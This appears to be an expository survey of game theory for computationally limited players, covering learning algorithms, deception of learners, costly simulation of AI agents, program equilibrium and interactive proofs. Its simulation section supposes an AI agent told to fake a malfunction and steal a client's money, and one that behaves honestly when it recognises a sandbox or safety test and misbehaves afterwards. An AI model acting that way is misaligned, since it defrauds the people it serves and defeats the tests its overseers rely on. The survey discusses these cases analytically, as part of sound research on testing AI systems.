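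Two players can use cryptography to coordinate their random moves in secret, even if the third player hears everything they say. Gossner (1998), in *Repeated games played by cryptographically sophisticated players*, assumes that players run in polynomial time, can talk in public, and have access to a trapdoor function, which is a one-way function that is easy to reverse for anyone who holds a secret key. He proves a folk theorem in which each player's minimum payoff is the most they could guarantee against opponents who coordinate their random moves. In the coin game, this lowers the third player's guarantee from −1/4 to −1/2. The result holds even if the third player has much more computing time than the others, as long as it is polynomial.

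Public-key encryption lets people exchange secrets over an open channel. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) shows that if such encryption exists, polynomial-time players who can keep information from one round to the next can efficiently find an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game. Earlier work had suggested that this problem was intractable.

Two players may be able to coordinate against a third without communicating if the third has limited memory. A third player who remembers the whole game can still guarantee −1/4, because the first two draw their strategies separately, so their next moves are independent given the full history. But if he has forgotten part of the history, their moves may look correlated to him in a way he can't predict.

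*Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) describes an example by Peretz in which two players who each remember k rounds can come close to repeating a loop of 2k rounds. In this loop their coins always match, but the shared side is random. A third player who remembers more than k rounds but fewer than 2k forgets the start of the loop before it comes around again. If he had only their recent moves to rely on, he would lose half the time, despite his longer memory.

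The third player can also see his own moves, so he can play patterns that record something about the others' earlier moves and use them to predict the next ones. He gives up some rounds to do this, and the other two can also read his moves, so he must avoid giving them information that helps them coordinate. Peretz showed that this defence can fail even if the third player's memory is longer by any fixed factor, such as 100. For each factor, there is a version of the game in which the first two players can hold his payoff close to −1/2. In these versions, the first player has many copies of one move, which look different but give the same payoff.

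Bavly and Peretz prove that the weaker players' coordination per round is at most proportional to k/m, where k is the number of rounds the weaker players remember and m is the number the third player remembers. If m grows faster than any fixed multiple of k, hidden coordination eventually stops working. An earlier result by Gilad Bavly and Abraham Neyman had guaranteed this only when the third player's memory was exponentially longer than the others'.

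In the coin game, the third player's prospects therefore depend on his memory as follows:

| How the third player's memory m compares with k, as both grow | What he can guarantee per round |
|---|---|
| A fixed multiple of k | Can be close to −1/2, if the first player has enough copies of a move |
| Faster than any multiple of k, but slower than exponentially | About −1/4 |
| Exponentially, with a large enough constant | About 0 |

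In the last row he can predict both opponents and avoid matching them. The middle row may apply only when his advantage is very large. The simpler form of Bavly and Peretz's bound limits his loss from coordination in this game to about 2.9·√(k/m) a round. If his memory is 100 times as long as theirs, the limit is 0.29, which guarantees nothing because he could lose at most 0.25 to coordination. If it is 10,000 times as long, the limit is about 0.03.

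## Learning algorithms against an opponent who knows them

The weaker player can adjust her strategy as she plays, favouring actions that have worked well so far, instead of fixing it in advance. Bidders in online auctions and retailers who set prices by computer use such rules. Many of the rules are public, so an opponent with more computing power can work out how each of his moves will change hers and plan ahead. The literature calls the weaker player the "learner" and the stronger player the "optimizer". The optimizer knows both payoff tables and the learner's rule.

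### What a learning rule guarantees

After a game of 1,000 rounds, the learner can calculate what each of her actions would have earned if she had played it in every round and her opponent's moves had stayed the same. Her regret is the highest of these totals minus what she actually earned. A no-regret rule is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

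In a zero-sum game, low regret guarantees the learner nearly the value of the game. The opponent's moves over all rounds form some mix of his actions, and against any mix at least one of her actions earns the value or more on average. Her average payoff can therefore fall below the value by at most her regret per round.

The best-known no-regret rule is Hedge, also called multiplicative weights. The learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and plays each with probability proportional to e^(η × total), where η is a small number called the learning rate. In matching pennies with 10,000 rounds and η = 0.012, an action that is 100 units ahead is played with probability 77%, and one that is 300 units ahead with probability 97%. The learner's regret is at most (ln 2)/η + 10,000η/2, or about 118 units, so an optimizer who knows the rule and has unlimited computing power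 wins at most 0.012 a round on average. Against a deterministic machine, he would eventually win every round. Hedge takes almost no computation, but the learner needs fresh private randomness in each round.

The no-regret guarantee is weaker when the opponent reacts to the learner, because regret is calculated as if his moves would have stayed the same whatever she did. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting would always have earned one unit more than cooperating against the same moves, so a no-regret learner ends up defecting in nearly every round. Against tit-for-tat, she then earns 1 a round, while steady cooperation would have earned her 3.

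### The optimizer as Stackelberg leader

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that an optimizer can always get about the Stackelberg payoff from a no-regret learner, under the mild assumption that none of the learner's actions is redundant. In every round, the optimizer plays the leader's Stackelberg mixed strategy, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. Every other response then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can choose it in only a vanishing share of rounds.

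In Conitzer's small game, suppose the optimizer plays up 40% of the time. The learner's average payoff is 0.6 from right and 0.4 from left, so each round of left adds 0.2 to her regret. If her regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 118, she plays left in at most 590 of them. In the rest, the optimizer averages 2.4. If he played up closer to half the time, he would get more, but she would take longer to settle on right because her payoffs from the two actions would be almost equal.

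The opponent does not have to announce anything or make the learner believe a promise, since she responds to what he has done. If he gives in to the temptation to play up more often, her totals shift and she switches to left.

### Earning more than a leader

Some learners give the optimizer more than this. Deng and colleagues consider "mean-based" rules, which give very little probability to any action whose total is far behind another's. Hedge is one of them. The following game is theirs, with one small payoff set to 0.1 for illustration. The optimizer chooses the row, and his payoff comes first:

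| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A leader can get at most 0 here. If he commits to playing bottom more than half the time, the follower plays middle and the leader loses 2. If he commits to playing bottom at most half the time, no response by the follower gives him more than 0 on average.

Against a mean-based learner, he can play top for the first half of the game and bottom for the second. With 1,000 rounds and a learner who always plays the action with the highest total, the game goes roughly like this:

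| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Optimizer earns | Totals at the end (left, middle, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | top | left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | bottom | left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | bottom | right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

He averages 0.9 a round. Middle is her best response to bottom, but it did so badly in the first 500 rounds that its total payoff only catches up as the game ends. Deng and colleagues show that as the small payoff shrinks and the game gets longer, his average approaches 1 against any mean-based learner.

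The learner's regret in this run is about 0, because she earned roughly nothing and no single action played in every round would have earned her more. Her mistake is visible only in the 450 rounds in which she played right. The optimizer always played bottom in those rounds, so playing middle would have earned her 450.

Swap regret measures this kind of mistake by comparing, for each action, the learner's payoff in the rounds where she played it with what another action would have earned in those rounds. If the learner has no swap regret, the optimizer can earn at most about the Stackelberg payoff. In the rounds where she plays any given action, the optimizer's moves form some mix, and her action must be nearly a best response to it. A leader could have committed to that mix and got the same response, so the optimizer's average payoff in those rounds cannot be noticeably above the Stackelberg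 payoff. Since this holds for each of her actions, it holds for the whole game.

An optimizer can't get more than its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner that has only two actions. Deng and colleagues prove that any no-regret rule then has no swap regret either, so in Conitzer's game the optimizer can't get more than about 2.5 a round. In zero-sum games, the regret bound is already enough to limit the optimizer to the value of the game.

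The learner can get this protection with little extra computation, since Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret rule into one with no swap regret. Without it, the learner can lose a lot. Mark Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller who repeatedly auctions items to a mean-based buyer can collect nearly everything the items are worth to her, more than he could get from a strategic buyer.

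A learner with no swap regret may reveal her preferences sooner. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) considers an optimizer who must discover his Stackelberg strategy through play. In one family of games, the number of rounds he needs grows polynomially with the number of actions if she has no swap regret, but exponentially if she uses a mean-based no-regret rule.

The optimizer's guarantee also depends on facing a single learner. Against two no-regret learners, he can earn less than the Stackelberg payoff, according to *Playing against no-regret players* (2022), because the learners may settle on a correlated pattern of play that is worse for him.

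### Deceiving a learner who trusts the past

A simpler rule, originally called fictitious play, is to play the move that would have done best so far, with no randomness. It would be the right rule if the opponent drew each move from the same fixed distribution, but it is not a no-regret rule, because an opponent who knows it can predict every move.

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, 2026) study how much an optimizer gains by exploiting this trust. They call play non-deceptive if it follows one fixed, publicly known mix of moves. The "deception bonus" is how much more the best sequence of moves earns than the best such mix, which is the Stackelberg leader's strategy. They compare deceptive play to that of a pool shark, who plays badly until the opponent agrees to play for money.

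One of their games is matching pennies with a third option for the learner that is almost worthless:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, δ |
| **B** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, δ |

The optimizer again picks the row. The bonus δ is so small that it adds up to less than 1 over the whole game. The best he can do with an announced mix is to play each row half the time, in which case she chooses C and he gets 0. But suppose he alternates B and A, and she breaks ties by taking the leftmost column:

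| Round | Her totals before the round (A, B, C) | She plays | He plays | He earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | A | B | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 1, δ | B | A | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2δ | C | B | 0 |
| 4 | −1, 1, 3δ | B | A | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 4δ | C | B | 0 |
| 6 | −1, 1, 5δ | B | A | 1 |

He has 4 units after six rounds and gains one more every two rounds, so he earns 501 over 1,000 rounds. A learner who only counts his moves sees an even mix, but every time he plays B, she expects another B, and he plays A.

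Alternating works far less well against Hedge. In ordinary matching pennies, it gives him an edge only in every second round, when her totals differ by two units. With η = 0.012, her probabilities of playing the two sides then differ by only about 0.012. He earns about 60 units in 10,000 rounds, compared with roughly 5,000 against fictitious play in the game above.

In a variant of this game, the optimizer has a third row, where he gains a large amount K and the learner loses K if she plays C. He plays B and A to make her totals equal, then plays the third row as she moves to C. After that she avoids C, and he wins 1 a round by predicting her moves. An announced mix would have earned him almost nothing, so the bonus can be as large as K. There is no bonus if one of her actions is always best for her, because he cannot lure her away from it.

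Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus in games with random payoffs, with 500 trials per setting. It was substantial in zero-sum games and grew with the number of actions. In games that were not zero-sum, it was consistently low. They suggest that players in those games can often find an outcome that suits both, which leaves less to gain from deception.

### When the best plan is too hard to find

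In these small games, the optimizer can find a good sequence by hand. In general, he may have to prepare for a very long time before he gets any reward. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game in which he has five actions and the learner has seven, and only one pair of actions rewards him. She plays her action in that pair only when several of her totals are exactly zero at once. The payoffs are built from the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, so those totals first reach zero together after 12,900 rounds, and he can get the reward only in round 12,901.

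An opponent who knows that the learner uses fictitious play can compute his best plan exactly if he has few actions. The learner's choices depend only on how often the opponent has played each action, so the opponent needs to record only the best total payoff for each combination of counts. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, the table has about a million entries, but with ten actions it could need up to 10³⁰.

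Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best plan against fictitious play is NP-hard. An efficient method is therefore unlikely to exist, because it would also solve thousands of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. Getting within a constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard too, as is getting within T^α of it for any α below 1, where T is the number of rounds. These results also hold in zero-sum games. But a gap of T^α, averaged over all rounds, shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer, so the theorem does not rule out an easily computed plan whose average payoff comes close to the best in a long game.

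*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that, outside zero-sum games, no efficient method can guarantee the optimizer a plan within some fixed amount per round of the best one against Hedge, unless P = NP. The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game where the optimizer's actions are the roads between cities, and planning well against the learner amounts to finding a good tour. An earlier paper, *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024), shows only that, against fictitious play, it is hard to tell whether the optimizer can earn T or at most T − 1 over T rounds.

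Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extend this to every deterministic mean-based rule that drops lagging actions fast enough. The problem is still hard when the optimizer may mix his actions in every round but is compared with the best sequence of single actions. *Planning Against Learning in Rank-1 Games* (2026) proves that it also remains hard in games close to zero-sum, for a continuous-time version of Hedge. In these games, the two players' payoffs for each pair of actions add up to the product of a row factor and a column factor, whereas in a zero-sum game they add up to zero.

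These results give the learner limited protection. They concern the hardest games, in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds. The fixed loss per round may also be tiny, since the travelling salesman result behind the 2025 proof only rules out efficiently finding a tour within about 0.2% of the shortest. And an optimizer who can't find the best plan can still compute the Stackelberg strategy efficiently and earn its payoff.

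In a zero-sum game against a no-regret learner, an opponent who knows her algorithm hardly needs to plan. If he plays a best response to her current probabilities in every round, he earns at least the value of the game each time. No plan can earn him more in total than the value of the game in every round plus her regret. So, as Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out, best responding falls short of the best plan by at most her regret. If her regret is small, a better plan gains him little. The problem is difficult when she can be exploited by a large amount but the way to do it is hard to find.

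### Copying the better-paid player

An even simpler rule is for a player to repeat her last action unless her opponent earned strictly more in the previous round, in which case she copies his. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) studies this rule in symmetric games, where both players have the same actions and payoffs. The imitator's opponent knows her rule and her first move, never makes a mistake, is infinitely patient and tries only to maximise his total lead over her.

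The opponent gains on the learner only in rounds when his action earns more than hers, and she then adopts that action. To gain again, he needs an action that beats the new one. Since he has finitely many actions, he either runs out of such actions or repeats one. Duersch and colleagues therefore prove that his lead can grow without limit if and only if the game contains a set of actions in which each one is beaten by another in the set. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. If she starts with rock, he plays paper, scissors, rock and so on, and wins every round.

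Many economic games contain no such loop. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, the price is 12 minus their combined output, and production costs nothing. If one firm produces x and the other y, the first firm's lead in profit is (x − y)(12 − x − y), which equals (12x − x²) − (12y − y²). If we call 12x − x² the score of output x, the lead in any round is the difference between the two firms' scores. When the imitator copies her opponent's last output, she takes on his last score, so his leads over all rounds add up to his final score minus her first. If she starts at an output of 3, her first score is 27. The highest possible score is 36, at an output of 6, so his total lead can never exceed 9, whether he moves to 6 in one step or several.

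Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Once Beaten, Never Again*, prove that in all symmetric exact potential games, an imitator's total loss is at most the largest payoff difference possible in a single round.

Taking that lead can leave the opponent much worse off. Once the imitator produces 6, his best output is 3, which earns him 9 a round. If he had matched her original output of 3, they would both have earned 18. She now earns 18 to his 9, so she has no reason to change. Her output of 6 is also what a Stackelberg leader would choose in this market. In the prisoner's dilemma, an imitator who starts by cooperating behaves exactly like the grim strategy, because once she has copied a defection she never earns less than a player who cooperates, and so never switches back.

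"Unbeatable" refers only to the difference between the two payoffs, so the imitator may still do badly. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. An opponent who goes straight while the imitator swerves gets 3 units ahead, and she then goes straight too. If he keeps going straight out of spite, both get 0 forever, although she could have guaranteed herself 1 by always swerving. A no-regret rule would have protected her from this.

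An experiment inspired the theorem. In *Rage against the machines*, Duersch, Kolb and colleagues had people play a market game of this type over the internet against programs that followed standard learning rules. Each program imitated, chose the best response, used fictitious play, repeated what had been rewarded or proceeded by trial and error. The players, who did not know which rule they faced, often tried to influence the program's later moves, which the experimenters call strategic teaching. On average, they easily beat every program except the imitator.

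The market with a price of 12 minus total output suggests why. A program that plays the best response to the last round produces 3 when the person produces 6. If the person keeps producing 6, they earn 18 a round, compared with the 16 each firm earns in equilibrium, and the program earns 9. The imitator also produces 6, so the price falls to zero and the person earns nothing.

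## When one player can simulate the other at a cost

The optimizers of the last section knew their opponent's rule for free and could profit from it over thousands of rounds. But running an opponent's procedure may cost money, and the game may last only one round. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies one-round games in which one player, the simulator, can pay a fixed cost c to learn the other player's actual move and then play a best response to it. If she does not pay, both players choose without seeing each other's move.

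One example is an AI agent whose code another player can run in advance. The simulator needs only the code and enough computing power to run it, so she need not be cleverer than the agent.

### The trust game

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest, and a company offers to let its AI agent manage the money. If the agent is honest, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and the company split. But the company may have told the agent to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. If Alice trusts the company, it does better by cheating, so in every equilibrium she walks away and neither gains anything.

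Suppose the company now shares the agent's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the agent in a sandbox and see what it will do. If the agent turns out to be honest, she hands over the money, and otherwise she walks away. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

| | Company is honest | Company cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
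| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice simulated every time, the company would always be honest, so she could save $7,000 by trusting it without simulating. But if she did that, the company would cheat. In the equilibrium with simulation, both therefore randomize, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent.

Suppose the company cheats with probability d. Compared with blind trust, simulating costs Alice 7 and saves her 100 whenever the company would have cheated. She is indifferent when 100d = 7, so d = 7/100.

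Suppose Alice simulates the company with probability s and otherwise trusts it blindly. The company gets 25 if it is honest, whether or not she simulates it. If it cheats, it gets 150 when she doesn't simulate it and nothing when she does. It is indifferent between honesty and cheating when 150(1 − s) = 25, which gives s = 5/6.

Alice's expected payoff is 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25, and the company's is 25. Compared with the equilibrium in which she walks away, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

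The same calculation works for other costs:

| Cost of simulating | Company cheats | Alice simulates | Alice's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| More than $20,000 | Often | Never | 0 | 0 |

Alice does not simulate more often when simulation gets cheaper, because her rate depends only on what the company could gain by cheating. The company cheats just often enough to make simulating worth its cost, so it cheats less as simulation gets cheaper. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Except at a finite number of breakpoints, a small change in the simulation cost c leaves the simulator's equilibrium strategy unchanged and shifts the simulated player's by an amount proportional to the change in c.

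The bad equilibrium also remains. If the company cheats at least 72% of the time, simulating would reveal an honest agent too rarely to be worth $7,000, so Alice walks away without simulating. The company then loses nothing by cheating. Simulation makes a better outcome possible but doesn't guarantee that the players will reach it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) contrasts this approach with "safe Pareto improvements", a way of judging changes to a game without assuming how the players will resolve it. The paper studies agreements that the other players or an outsider can check afterwards by observing the game.

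### Who gains from the power to simulate

If the cost c of simulating is more than the simulator could ever gain from it, the game is the same as it would be without simulation. If a subsidy makes c negative, the simulator always simulates. This makes the simulated player the Stackelberg leader, but he can commit only to a single move, because the simulator also sees the result of any coin he flips.

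The trust game is an example of what Kovařík and colleagues call a generalized trust game, in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to one move in advance. If the cost of simulation is low enough, all such games except some with tied payoffs have an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game. As in the trust game, the simulated player usually plays the move he would have committed to and occasionally deviates.

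In zero-sum games, simulation can help only the simulator. In matching pennies, if she can see her opponent's coin for 0.10 a round, she earns 0.90 a round instead of an average of 0. Her opponent loses 1 a round, even if he flips a fair coin.

The simulator herself can also lose from being able to simulate. In the Commitment Game, the row player is the simulator, and her payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
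|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses left, which earns him one unit more than right whatever the row player does. She replies with down, so she gets 2 and he gets 1. If she always simulates him, his choice determines her reply. Left leads to down, which gives him 1, and right leads to up, which gives him 2. He therefore chooses right, and she gets 1. This is Conitzer's small game with one payoff changed, so that the follower (the row player) gets 2 instead of 1 when nobody commits. In this version, commitment helps the leader (the column player) at the follower's expense.

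The row player can ignore an unsubsidized simulator, and the original outcome remains an equilibrium, but there is now a second one. If simulating costs 0.10, the column player plays right 95% of the time in this equilibrium, and the row player simulates half the time and otherwise plays up. She averages 0.95 and he averages 2. Returning to down would earn her only 0.10 while he keeps playing right 95% of the time.

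The game of chicken is similar. If one driver can foresee the other's choice and always responds in her own interest, the other goes straight and she swerves. With the payoffs used earlier, he gets 4 and she gets 1.

Simulation can also hurt both players when cooperation depends on a secret. In another example from the 2023 paper, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second partner then protects his share with a four-letter password, and the first may try to guess it and steal the money. A wrong guess sends her to jail, and there are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation she doesn't try. If she can cheaply simulate his choice of password, she will steal the money, so he refuses to start the business, and both are worse off than if simulation were too expensive to use.

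In some games, both players profit only if simulation has a moderate cost. Kovařík and colleagues construct one that is unfair to the simulator if she never simulates and unfair to the other player if she always does, and either player can refuse to take part. In general, it is computationally hard to tell whether simulation creates an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game. But if the payoffs have no ties or special relationships between them and the simulation cost is low, all the equilibria can be found in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

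### What the model assumes

The simulated player must be unable to tell that he is in a simulation, or at least unable to react to it. If the company's agent could recognize the sandbox, it would be honest there and steal the money afterwards, and Alice would have wasted her $7,000. Similarly, some diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about safety tests. If a strategic AI system can recognize the tests and cares only about what happens afterwards, they reveal nothing about how it will behave in use. If it can't recognize them, they can both catch misbehaviour and limit how much of it is worth risking.

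The 2023 paper warns that this condition will become harder to meet as situations get more complicated and AI agents more capable. The simulator also has to know that she is simulating the agent she will face, because the other side could give her false code or change the code after sharing it.

The model also assumes that the simulator always plays a best response to what the simulation shows, so she cannot make threats. In the Commitment Game, she would keep her payoff of 2 if she could commit to playing down whatever she saw, because the column player's best reply is left when he is certain she will play down. That commitment is hard to keep once she has seen him play right, since up then earns her 1 and down earns her nothing. The automaton that blackmailed an unlimited opponent had the same advantage as the column player here.

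Finally, the simulation shows the move that the other player will make, including the result of any random choice. This assumption is reasonable if that player's random numbers come from a pseudorandom generator whose seed the simulator has, but less reasonable if the player draws them from a physical source at the moment of play.

### Simulating a player with private randomness

*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which the simulator sees only the probabilities with which the other player will choose each move. In its setting, Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay to analyse the robot but not Bob.

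What Alice learns therefore depends on whether Bob or his robot randomizes. In rock-paper-scissors, if Bob sends a robot that plays each move with probability one third, Alice learns nothing useful by analyzing it. If he instead picks at random among three robots that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, she learns his exact move.

Private randomness protects Bob in rock-paper-scissors, but it can ruin a trust game. Suppose Alice can lend Bob $100,000, and he uses it to make a $40,000 profit. If his robot cooperates, each gets $20,000. If it defects, he keeps her $100,000. Analysing the robot costs her $2,000. If the analysis showed the robot's actual move, then by the same calculation as in the first trust game, Bob would cheat 2% of the time and Alice would analyse the robot 80% of the time. She would average $17,600 and he would average $20,000.

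If the analysis shows only how likely the robot is to cooperate, Bob has no reason to send one that always does. Alice would still trust a robot that cooperates 99% of the time, and it would earn him more. He can lower the probability of cooperation, p, until Alice is indifferent between trusting the robot and walking away, which happens when 20p = 100(1 − p), so p = 5/6. At 85%, she would on average recover the $2,000 the analysis costs, but she has already spent it when she decides whether to trust the robot, so Bob need not leave her enough to cover it. Since she foresees this, she does not pay for the analysis. Without it, Bob's robot would always defect, so she walks away.

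Kovařík and colleagues prove that letting one player see the odds of the other's moves cannot create an equilibrium better for both if the simulated player observes the simulator's move before choosing his own. Bob's robot is in this position because it can steal the money only after Alice has lent it. The simulated player can adjust his response until the simulator gets no more than she could guarantee herself without simulating, so she has no reason to simulate.

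Giving Alice an option between full trust and refusal can solve the problem. Suppose she can lend the money through a safer but more heavily taxed arrangement, under which each gets $10,000 if the robot cooperates and she loses only $25,000 to Bob if it defects. She prefers this arrangement to full trust if the robot cooperates less than 15/17 (about 88.2%) of the time. Letting the rate fall below that would cut Bob's expected profit from about $29,400 to about $11,800, so he keeps it at 15/17.

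There is then an equilibrium in which Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot but sends one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice analyses the robot in about 31% of cases and otherwise chooses partial trust without looking. The payoffs in the different versions are:

| What Alice can do | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or walk away, with no analysis | 0 | 0 |
| Pay to see the robot's move | $17,600 | $20,000 |
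| Pay to see only the odds | 0 | 0 |
| Pay to see only the odds, with partial trust available | about $3,400 | about $17,200 |

Kovařík and colleagues also find that seeing the odds can help when the players must coordinate as well as trust each other, and can even be better for both than seeing the actual move. In the password example, a randomly generated password stays secret if the partner can see only the odds, so the business can go ahead. In other games, private randomness shifts the gains to the simulated player. If the column player in the Commitment Game can commit to odds, he can play left just under a third of the time. The row player's best response is still up, but her average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.67, while his rises from 2 to about 2.33.

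### When each side can simulate the other

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that can read each other's source code before moving. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and neither gains by submitting anything else. However, two such programs that differ in a single irrelevant line will defect against each other. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for these games.

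A program that runs its opponent avoids this problem because it responds to what the opponent does, however its code is written. But if each program runs the other, neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. If that probability is 5%, two such programs finish after an average of 20 runs. With three players, each program would have to run two others, which would each run two more, so the simulations may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving the programs a shared random sequence that determines how deep the simulations go. It proves a folk theorem for such programs, and shows that without shared randomness, simulation cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

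Language models can now write such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had them do so in repeated games and found cooperative, payoff-maximizing and deceptive strategies. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) fixes a list of eight programs, including tit-for-tat, and analyzes which ones players would choose in equilibrium. It gives a computer-checked proof of the outcome for every pair of programs.

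The two players can also watch a simulation together. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider two AI agents that see a simulation of their own encounter before playing a prisoner's dilemma. If the simulated agents see no simulation themselves, watching changes nothing, because an agent that has watched one knows that it is in the real game and defects. The device that runs the simulation therefore simulates the whole situation, including itself, and each time there is a small chance, say 1%, that it does not start another simulation. The agents cannot tell whether they are real, although only the real agents' moves affect the payoffs.

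Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in a simulation. An agent that has seen none and considers defecting has a 1% chance of being real, in which case it gets 4 under the payoffs used earlier. Otherwise it is being simulated, and the real agents will see its defection and defect too, for a payoff of 1. Defecting therefore has an expected payoff of 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03, compared with 3 for cooperating.

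Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which later rounds count for less, with the deepest simulation as round one. The folk theorem therefore applies, and extortion is possible. For example, one agent could threaten to defect forever unless the other accepts being cheated whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect the agents' owners to agree to use the simulation only if the resulting equilibrium leaves every owner better off than without it.

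## A weak checker and an all-powerful prover

A player who cannot run her opponent's procedure may still be able to question him. Suppose she has little computing time, he has no limit on his, and she wants the answer to a problem that only he can solve. He may lie, so his answer is useful to her only if she can check it without solving the problem herself. This is often possible because checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trial and error takes 23 divisions, one for each prime from 2 to 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

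Some answers are harder to check. If the prover says that a puzzle has no solution, or exactly 4,118 solutions, the obvious proof is a list of every possible arrangement, which may be far too long to read. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985 to get round this. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) defines an interactive proof as an exchange of messages between a polynomial-time checker with random coins and a computationally unlimited prover, after which the checker accepts or rejects. An honest prover can convince the checker of a true statement, but no prover has more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one.

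Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check sums with astronomically many terms. Adi Shamir used it to show that a weak checker, with a prover's help, can settle any question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took, and no others. Computer scientists write this as IP = PSPACE. For example, a prover can convince her that the first player wins turn-limited Go on a very large board, although she could never work this out herself.

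### The sum-check protocol

Suppose the prover claims to know the sum of the polynomial x² + 3xy + 2y over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 2, 1 and 6, so the sum is 9. The checker could add these herself, but with 60 variables there would be about 10¹⁸ values to add.

The checker and the prover calculate modulo 13, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13. The 13 possible remainders, 0 to 12, form a field (a number system in which one can divide by anything except 0). The protocol relies on the fact that two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points.

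The prover first adds up over y only and sends the result, a polynomial in x alone. The checker tests whether its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total. She then draws a random number for x, and the two of them repeat the step for y. At the end, she calculates a single value of the original polynomial herself. Here is an honest run, next to one in which the prover claims that the sum is 10:

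| Step | Honest prover | Lying prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 9 | 10 |
| Prover's polynomial in x | 2x² + 3x + 2 | 10x² + 12x + 7 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 7 = 9, as claimed | 7 + 3 = 10, as claimed |
| Checker draws x = 5; value there | 2 | 5 |
| Prover's polynomial in y | 4y + 12 | 4y² + 11y + 8 |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 12 + 3 = 2, as required | 8 + 10 = 5, as required |
| Checker draws y = 7; value there | 1 | 8 |
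| Checker's own value of x² + 3xy + 2y | 1 | 1 |
| Result | accepts | rejects |

The liar could not send the true polynomial in x, because its values add up to 9, not the sum he had claimed. He sent a false one that agrees with it only at 3 and 4. If the checker had drawn either number, he could have told the truth from then on and she would have accepted the wrong sum. She drew 5, so he had to defend a second false claim. His polynomial in y agrees with the true one only at 2 and 6, and she drew 7, so he was again left with a false claim.

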